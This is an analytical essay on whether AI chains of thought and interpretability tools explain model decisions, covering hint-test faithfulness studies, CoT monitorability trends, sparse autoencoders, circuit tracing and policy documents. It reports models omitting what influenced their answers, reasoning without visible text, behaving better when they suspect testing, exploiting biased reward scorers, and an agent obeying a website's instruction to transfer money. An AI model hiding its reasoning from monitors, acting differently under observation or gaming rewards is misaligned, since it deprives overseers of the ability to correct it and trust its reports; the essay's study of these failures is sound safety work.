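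Barez and colleagues also overstate a result. They write that models "almost never" acknowledged the hint's influence, just before giving acknowledgment rates of 25% and 39%. An official who copied the phrase without the figures would pass on a stronger claim than Chen and colleagues' results support.

### What 1,000 papers claim

Barez and colleagues also wanted to know how often researchers present chains of thought as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to early June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and used a term such as "chain-of-thought" in the abstract. A program split each paper into passages and selected the four most relevant to the question. It passed these to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which sorted the papers into three groups:

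- 24.4% described chains of thought as interpretable and used them to build a model or dataset of their own;
- 3.4% described them as interpretable without building on them;
- 72.2% did neither.

The abstract's figure of about 25% covers only the first group. The first two groups together make up 27.8%, so the abstract slightly understates how many papers made the claim.

The researchers asked GPT-4o a leading question. They first stated that chains of thought are *not* interpretable, then that some papers "still" describe them as interpretable. This could have led GPT-4o to find the claim too often, but the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83%, with a false positive rate of 5%.

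According to the abstract, papers in high-stakes fields rely heavily on the claim. The sample supports this for autonomous driving, where 17 of 27 papers made the claim, and less clearly for medicine, where 16 of 42 did. It included only four papers on law, too few to support a conclusion about that field, and one of them made the claim. The survey measured what researchers write about their systems, so a policy text that cited it as evidence that a quarter of AI systems give misleading explanations would misstate both what the survey covered and what it measured.

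The recommendations are milder than the paper's title. Barez and colleagues would go on using chains of thought for communication and debugging, but would not treat them as sufficient evidence of how a model works without a further check. They suggest three:

- remove or reword a step and see whether the answer changes;
- train a second model to distinguish reasoning that led to an answer from text that only looks as if it did;
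- alter the internal activity connected with a step and measure the effect on the answer.

They acknowledge that these checks can show only that a written step contributed to the answer. Other reasons may still be missing from the text.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In the LessWrong post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) disputed the idea that an omitted reason makes a text unfaithful, arguing that researchers don't know a model's actual reasoning and so test something easier, whether the answer depends on anything besides the written text. Human explanations would fail this test too, since nobody lists every influence on a decision.

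Nostalgebraist also objected to experiments in which researchers insert errors into the reasoning. Suppose they make a model's text state that everyone in France speaks Italian, then let the model name the main language of Paris. If it answers "French", it counts as unfaithful, although it has only declined to repeat somebody else's mistake. This is a good objection to that kind of experiment. It is less convincing against the hint test, where the model leaves out something that changed its answer. (Nostalgebraist later added a note that the post's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment was wrong, though not in a way that affected its conclusions.)

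Zaman and Srivastava tested this idea by running the hint test on three small open models. Like earlier researchers, they found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any summary of a large network must leave something out.

They used two other tests to find out whether the models had relied on these texts. In the first, they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% with one model and one type of hint. In the second, they adjusted a model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. For the smallest model, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

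A further experiment divides the hint's effect into two parts. Write *p(x, c)* for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a question *x* and reasoning *c*. Let *x′* be the question with the hint, and *c′* the reasoning that the model writes after seeing the hint. Then, averaged over the questions,

direct effect = *p(x′, c)* − *p(x, c)*

indirect effect = *p(x, c′)* − *p(x, c)*

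For example, suppose the probability is 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written with it gives 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect with all three models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

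A chain of thought sometimes affects the model's answer, rather than being made up afterwards, but it can still hide the reason for the decision. Suppose a bank's model responds to a woman's postcode by writing at length about her short credit history, then refuses her application because of what it wrote. Replacing the text with dots might well change the decision, so the text would pass a test of whether it affects the answer. The woman still wouldn't learn that her postcode had counted against her.

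The paper's most striking number needs careful reading. Zaman and Srivastava had the models answer each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. If *n* texts led to the hinted answer and *m* of those mention the hint, the chance is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* texts out of *a*. With the professor hint and sixteen texts, it reached nearly 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two.

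The value can be high even when few texts mention the hint. If 3 out of 20 do, the value is 15% for one text and more than 99% for sixteen. A refused applicant would receive only one text. Zaman and Srivastava also suggest in their abstract that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from "tight token limits" (limits on the length of the text). But they did not test longer texts, because they considered that method unreliable, and generated more texts instead.

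Extra attempts made little difference with the other two hints, one hidden in formatting code and one that marked the suggested answer with black squares. By the researchers' logic, an incomplete text should mention the hint given enough attempts, so these results suggest that the reasoning was unfaithful rather than just incomplete. A larger reasoning model did somewhat better on both hints.

The researchers also used another language model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When the researchers repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on texts that contained none of the hint's words, their findings did not change. The 90% figure depends on the same judge, but they did not check that figure this way.

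Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They show that when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, that alone doesn't prove it is unfaithful, and they say they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

### Catching a problem and explaining an output

A chain of thought can be worth reading even if it is a poor explanation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend having an automated monitor read the model's reasoning and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave, so that a person or a program can review or block the action. The 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

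Suppose an assistant that pays a company's bills writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", one of the paper's examples of what models have written. A monitor that catches this sentence is useful even if the text omits much of what led to the payment. If the monitor finds nothing, the company learns much less, because the model may not have written down its reasons. Korbak and colleagues warn against "a false sense of safety" for this reason.

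An explanation for a refused applicant has to meet a different standard. If her postcode affected the decision and the explanation omits it, the explanation is inadequate, even if the bank has caught many problems by reading other chains of thought. Evidence that monitoring works therefore doesn't show that chains of thought explain decisions. Monitoring may also still be useful despite the low rates in the hint test.

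Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring may work. Models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and in a transformer a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. The text serves as working memory, like the intermediate results a person writes down in long division. People can usually read it because the models learned from human language.

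They add that other relevant reasoning may still be missing from the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) supports that caution with experiments on four models, which found monitoring failures at three levels of how much a model needs the text to reach its answer.

Training can affect the two uses of a chain of thought differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines models trained to write shorter reasoning. Faithfulness mostly fell, but monitorability was mostly preserved. In this paper, faithfulness means how well the text helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions, and monitorability means whether the text reveals that something the researchers added influenced the answer. This definition of monitorability is close to the hint test, which Turpin, Chen and their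 colleagues used to measure faithfulness, so a reader who compared only the terms could think the papers contradict each other.

### Visible reasoning at the end of 2026

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues called monitoring a "fragile" opportunity because developers could lose it by changing how they build models. Developers might train a model so heavily on right answers that its text drifts from readable language. They might reward reasoning for looking good, which could make it less faithful. Or they might adopt designs that reason without words. Researchers have since measured some of what the paper forecast.

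On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of the time the models took.

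The result weakens the argument from necessity. An ordinary loan decision probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model like Astra may not need to write anything to reach one. A reader therefore cannot assume that the decision depended on what the model wrote.

AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for ordinary use.

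A month earlier, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better in their initial training also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over its text, as can training on text that other models wrote.

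Wang and colleagues conclude that models "will become harder to monitor" through their chains of thought as developers scale the models up. This is a forecast based on the two abilities, which they call imperfect proxies for monitorability.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and called this "good news" for monitoring. It also found that control decreased with more post-training, the later stage of training that includes reinforcement learning. By November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both results may be right for the models tested, but a policy text that cited only the March findings would have been out of date within eight months.

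A decline in monitorability may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models directly for monitorability improved it, and links the gains to better faithfulness. The paper cautions that further training could undo the gains.

### What became of the warning

The warning about fragility reached company and government texts largely intact. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI writes that researchers there and across the industry worry that monitorability "may be fragile" to changes in training, data and scale. This claim is as strong as Korbak and colleagues' and shares several of its details.

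AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction for general readers, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques "could degrade as AI develops". For this claim it cites the institute's own May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, rather than the position paper. The report drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis.

The warning spread through people who worked on more than one of these texts at least as much as through citations. Korbak worked at AISI when the position paper appeared and also co-wrote OpenAI's November study. Joseph Bloom of AISI co-wrote the position paper and both of the institute's 2026 reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the position paper and the November study. Like NIST's publications on explanations, these texts do not independently confirm one another.

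Both the wording and the evidence became stronger between 2025 and 2026. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their position paper, which rests mainly on argument and earlier research, that monitorability "may be fragile". In December 2026, AISI wrote that several of the underlying properties "are weakening", based on pre-release tests of new models. The stronger wording is justified because the institute had measurements that Korbak and colleagues lacked.

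Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its risks. That recommendation became relevant in September 2026, when safety researchers said that Astra reasons less in visible text. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had himself signed the paper asking companies to report such changes. OpenAI's system card for Astra does report lower monitorability than in earlier models.

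The distinction between using a chain of thought to detect misbehavior and using it to explain a model's decisions has been preserved less well. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI writes that it is important to understand how AI systems make decisions, and describes monitoring a model's "internal reasoning" as a promising approach. But a monitor reads the written text, which Korbak and colleagues call an incomplete representation of the reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a company announcement from April 2026, has a similar problem. In it, Guan, Wang and colleagues write that monitorability "allows us to oversee a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior".

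An official who took either phrase literally could accept a chain of thought as the explanation a lender owes a refused applicant. Rules should require different evidence for monitoring than for explanation. For monitoring, a developer should measure how often the chain of thought exposes known problems, and repeat the measurement for every new model. For an explanation, the lender should check the stated reasons as it would check those from an attribution method, and also test whether facts the text leaves out, such as the postcode, affected the decision.

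## Mechanistic interpretability in papers, company statements and government plans

A bank's language model might use a postcode in a decision but leave it out of its written reasons. The bank could instead look inside the model for signs that it used the postcode. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are building tools for this. Company leaders have made large promises about the tools, and the US government wants more research on them.

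### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites internal activity

A language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn changes those numbers. Much of this computation happens in units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, although researchers had hoped that each would stand for one concept. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

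A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the list of numbers *x* as

*x* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

Each *d* is a pattern across the list, called a feature, and the *f* in front of it is that feature's strength. For any one word, nearly all the strengths are zero. The baseline *b* never changes, and the error term *e* is whatever the features fail to reproduce. In the standard version, researchers train the autoencoder to make

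‖*e*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first part penalises a large error, and the second penalises using many features at once. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), call the result a sparse, linear reconstruction.

Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should learn. After training, a person or another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and gives the feature a label, such as "Texas".

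A small error term can still matter. In a hypothetical bank model with only two neurons, the values for one applicant are 1.3 and 1.6. The autoencoder has learned a feature with the pattern (0.6, 0.8), which somebody has labelled "postcode". This feature is active at strength 2, which accounts for (1.2, 1.6) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0). Measured by squared length, the error is less than 1% of the activity. The next step computes the risk score as 8 times the first neuron minus 6 times the second, which gives 0.8. The postcode feature contributes 9.6 − 9.6 = 0, so the whole score comes from the error. Anyone who read only the features would wrongly attribute the score to the postcode.

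The features are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the test shows that an autoencoder can produce a full set of features and still miss most of the true ones.

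### How circuit tracing builds a replacement model

Features show which concepts are present but not how the model gets from them to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two companion papers on tracing these steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure has six steps:

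1. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts what each layer's neurons will output, using a few features from a large set. A feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. They replace the model's neurons with these features. The result is the replacement model.
3. For one particular prompt, they add back the errors the features make at each layer. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on.
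4. They draw a graph of how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, then delete the parts with little influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They group related features by hand and give each group a name.
6. They return to the original model, turn some of the groups up or down, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

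In one example, the researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step towards the answer. Alongside this two-step route, the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

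### What each measure of faithfulness tests

Researchers use several measures to judge these tools, and a good result on one says little about the others.

| Measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error term | Whether the features add up to nearly the same activity | Whether the small remainder decides the answer |
| Matching next words | Whether the replacement model chooses the same word as the original | Whether it reaches that word by the same route |
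| Interventions | Whether changing a feature in the original model has the predicted effect | Mechanisms that no feature represents |

Ameisen and colleagues report that their best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the model on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the model got wrong or on which it was at least 80% confident, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text.

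Once the researchers add the errors and copy the attention patterns, the replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. These two steps guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations.

Even some interventions are weaker tests than they appear, because the researchers hold part of the model at fixed values while they change a feature, so certain effects have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and rely most on changes in the model's final output, as in the swap of Texas for California.

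The error term appears in the graph as nodes that nobody can label. Arrows lead out of these nodes but not into them, so a reader can see that something unexplained affected the answer but not what it was or where it came from. The method also doesn't explain attention. If a bank's model used the line with an applicant's address to raise its estimate of her risk, the graph could show information coming from that line but not why the model attended to it.

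### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, based on their own judgement, that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of the model. They write that even in the successful cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a particular case but not how common it is. In its study of rhyming couplets, for instance, Claude often activated features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before starting the line that would end with it. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the features may not have captured its plan.

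Lindsey and colleagues also warn against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits. They see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss a computation important for safety. A policy text that cited the paper as showing that researchers can now follow a model's reasoning would therefore make a much broader claim than the paper does.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

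In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity, a safety task that other methods could also do. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on about 3,900 from different sources. The test set included harmful requests disguised with new tricks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it.

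The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers with weights learned from labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. With about twenty features, it did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap.

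The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, which leaves out the error term. On the new requests, this probe did significantly worse than one trained on the full activity, so the error term contained information that mattered for recognising harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders because of their own disappointing results and several others. They still considered the tool useful for exploring a problem. For example, it had helped them notice that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, so a detector could have separated them without recognizing harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover such flaws in data about as well.

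Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the probe experiment shows. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe, because a detector restricted to a few clear concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. He thinks the result is stronger evidence against the usefulness of interpretability for that task than against autoencoders in particular. The objection is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance to officials who hope to rely on the tools. Because a probe can flag a harmful request without explaining how the model works, its success is evidence that monitoring internal activity is useful, but not that researchers understand that activity.

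### The return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable, but several researchers now doubt that premise. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied what each neuron adds to a model's output, while much earlier work had concentrated on what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons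 generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. One neuron in the study adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer. The inputs are unrelated but the output is the same, so the neuron is easy to read by the new standard. A refused applicant might need the old standard, because if a neuron adds "high risk" both for missed payments and for certain postcodes, knowing its output doesn't tell her which of the two counted against her.

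Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, there could still be far too many for a person to read.

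For safety work, neurons have some of the same strengths and weaknesses as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. This would matter to a regulator who accepted unlearning as a safeguard, and tests of the models' answers alone could easily miss it.

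### Results and forecasts in Amodei's essay

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that people must learn to understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He often presents researchers' past work, his own expectations and his company's goals within a few paragraphs of one another.

| Amodei's statement | Kind of claim | Qualification |
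|---|---|---|
| Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Result | Even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts |
| Circuits show the steps in a model's thinking | Result | Researchers have found a small number by hand and expect millions |
| Several teams identified a flaw that another team had planted in a model | Result | Only some of them made good use of interpretability tools |
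| A reliable "MRI for AI" is 5–10 years away | Forecast | AI may become too powerful before then |
| Interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Company goal | He doesn't specify the problems or a detection rate |

Amodei qualifies the results himself, so he is more careful than a summary of the essay might suggest. But a few of his statements are stronger than the research behind them. He writes that a year earlier "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" and that "today we can". He does not mention that Lindsey and colleagues had estimated only the month before that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. He also describes the path from Dallas to Austin as part of the model without explaining that researchers found it in a replacement model. This simplification does little harm, because they had confirmed the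 path in the original model.

The figure of 30 million features is also easy to misread. It is a size that researchers chose before training the tool, not a count of things they discovered. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions for Haiku with anywhere from 300,000 to 30 million features. A larger number means a more detailed description, but it doesn't measure how much of the model anyone understands.

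Two other points in the essay are open to doubt. Marks reports that a simple search of the training data by meaning was also effective in Anthropic's exercise with the planted flaw, which makes the contribution of the interpretability tools less impressive. Amodei also calls the vast majority of neurons "an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts, but findings by Shone and Dunlap, researchers at his own company, have since put that view in doubt.

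Amodei thinks it makes no sense yet to make companies scan their models, because nobody could say what the law should require. He would have them disclose only their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also argues that the need for more time is a reason to restrict chip exports to China, and says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. None of this makes his account wrong, but a government should get its estimate of the field's progress from more than one company.

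### The American and European plans

The US government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its passage on interpretability opens with the claim that the inner workings of frontier AI systems "are poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Amodei had opened his essay with the same concern, but it was common in the field, so the similarity doesn't show that the drafters took it from him.

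The plan treats interpretability as a research goal. It directs DARPA to start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, working with the government's AI standards centre and the National Science Foundation. It also makes these subjects a priority in a national research strategy. The drafters don't claim that existing tools can detect deception or certify that a model is safe, so they don't overstate the research.

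The plan has a different purpose, though. Amodei worries most about models that deceive people or seek power. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan's reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. A programme with that aim might concentrate on making a model dependable enough for the armed forces to adopt, rather than on finding out whether it has goals of its own. The article in Insurance Journal criticises the plan for not addressing how much harder the problem would become with superintelligent systems.

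Commentators made the commitment sound larger than it was. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, described a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as "at the heart" of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. The item is tenth of fifteen under the first of the plan's three pillars, after items on deregulation, manufacturing and datasets. A reader of ARI's summary could reasonably expect a central programme with a large budget, but the plan only instructs agencies to begin a programme.

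The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the same month. Companies may voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The people who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter call the chapter a way of complying with one subset of the act's obligations, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website. CSET suggests that the chapter may nevertheless influence what other countries expect of AI developers.

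The code doesn't require mechanistic evidence before a model is released. Its examples of safety measures include emerging techniques, such as ways to achieve transparency into chains of thought. This possible safeguard concerns the text a model writes, not the activity inside it. A company that signed the code could therefore test its models extensively without ever using a sparse autoencoder. Leaving mechanistic tools optional is sensible given what they can do so far, but the code also gives companies little reason to develop them.

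### From full understanding to safety work

While governments were adopting interpretability as a goal, the leading research teams were giving up the most ambitious version of it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to problems on which it could measure progress. According to Wiblin, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, had told an interviewer earlier that year that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

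In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after an incident.

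Part of the reason is that models' reasoning is becoming less visible. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If developers can learn less from what a model writes, they need tools that read its internal activity more. This need is a good reason to build such tools, but it doesn't show that they work.

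The meaning of "interpretability" has shifted since the American plan appeared. Interpretability funding in 2025 might have paid for attempts to map a whole model, while in late 2026 it might pay for a probe that flags suspicious activity. The probe may well be the better use of the money, but an official who reports the result to a minister as "progress on interpretability" will probably give the impression that people understand the models better than before.

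The distinction also matters in company safety frameworks. Amodei forecast that formal interpretability tests would become a key part of how Anthropic checks its most capable models, including those at a high level of its safety framework. Anthropic has set more precise goals for other methods. In February 2026, it undertook to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match everyone who had taken part in its public reward programme for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with the programme's results. Outsiders can ask for that comparison and argue about it. This would not be possible with a promise to detect "most model problems", because there is no agreed list of problems to count.

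### What internal evidence can add

The best argument for the optimists is that looking inside a model has already revealed things its behaviour did not. One example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company described in the model's 2025 system card. During behavioural tests, the model sometimes said that it was probably being tested. Good results could then mean that it behaved well in general, or only when it suspected a test. More tests of the same kind couldn't settle the question, because the model might recognise those too.

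The researchers therefore looked for internal patterns linked to the model recognising a test, and weakened them while it worked through the scenarios. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. The behavioural tests alone had made it look somewhat safer than it was, and weakening these patterns revealed part of the difference.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points out that simply adding or subtracting a direction in the model's internal activity worked better in this audit than more complicated techniques. The audit is therefore stronger evidence for intervening on internal activity than for circuit graphs or large sets of features. Anthropic used the result to supplement its behavioural tests and did not rely on it as a safeguard.

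Lindsey and colleagues give another example, from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write what automated scorers rated highly, even where the scorers were biased. One bias favored chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended adding it to soup. The researchers expected the features for these biases to become active only when a bias was relevant, but they were active in every conversation with a user. Nobody could have learned this from the model's replies. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model suggested vegetables instead. However, the researchers already knew about the flaw, which an auditor of a new model would not.

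Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge their work by whether it lets someone take a useful action, and to compare it with simpler methods. They count Anthropic's use of a model's internal activity in a 2025 safety audit as a success, but report that such successes are a small part of the literature. In one benchmark, ordinary prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Most interpretability methods also need direct access to a model's internal numbers, which companies seldom give to outsiders, so a regulator who accepts a company's interpretability findings would often have no way to repeat them.

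Orgad and colleagues nevertheless argue that without interpretability, nobody can fully establish that a model's goals match human ones, since behavioural tests may miss a hidden capability for deception. This may be right, but it makes interpretability necessary, not sufficient. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suited to the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

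False confidence is most likely when a search finds nothing. One successful search is enough to find a dangerous mechanism, but to show that a model has none, researchers would have to account for everything that could matter, including the error term, which remains a largely unsolved problem. Lindsey and colleagues write that when their methods find no problem, people should change their estimate of the danger only very modestly.

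A calculation with invented numbers shows how modest the change can be. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. The company's tool finds such goals in a quarter of the models that have them and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

so the clean result has barely changed the regulator's view. With a tool that finds 95% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. A system card that reports a clean scan without a detection rate leaves the reader unable to tell these two situations apart. Companies could estimate the rate by planting flaws in test models, as Anthropic did, and having auditors who don't know about the flaws look for them. The estimate would be too high if planted flaws are easier to find than the ones that arise in ordinary training.

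## How international expert reports describe interpretability

Officials who don't want to depend on one company's view of interpretability can turn to two international reports, each of which has had two editions since January 2025. Independent researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the International AI Safety Report, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind comment on drafts. The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities. A committee of mostly researchers drafts it, and more than a hundred conference participants, some from AI companies, suggest changes.

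### What the reports cover

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The risks it lists include bias and threats to privacy. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The first Singapore Consensus (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on general-purpose AI, and the next one (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

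A bank's credit model that uses 23 facts from a table is also a narrow system. If an official justified a rule on credit scoring with a sentence from either report about how hard AI is to explain, the rule would cover additive models, which a person can read. The sentence would apply much better to a bank that asks a chatbot which applicants to refuse.

The two reports share contributors and cite each other. Bengio sat on both Singapore committees, and two other researchers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, worked on every edition of both reports. Song and colleagues built on the first safety report, and a later update to that report cites their Consensus for the statement that important evidence about safeguards is missing. Because the reports are not independent, their agreement about interpretability is weaker evidence than the long lists of names suggest.

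Song and colleagues also describe the safety report as "backed by 33 governments". The 33 bodies that nominated members of its panel were 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any government. The 2026 Consensus gives the figure as 29 national governments, which matches the list of countries in the second edition.

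### From "uniquely allow" to "could aid"

Song and colleagues introduce mechanistic interpretability by claiming, without a citation, that its techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". In the next sentence, they write more cautiously that the techniques "could aid in the discovery of system properties". They add that the techniques, if thorough enough, could help developers build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low.

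In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues removed the first claim and kept the second, narrowing it to "safety-related" properties. They also dropped the mention of safety cases from the passage. The cautious second claim was there from the start, though someone who compared only the opening sentences would think the drafters had written it to replace the bold first one.

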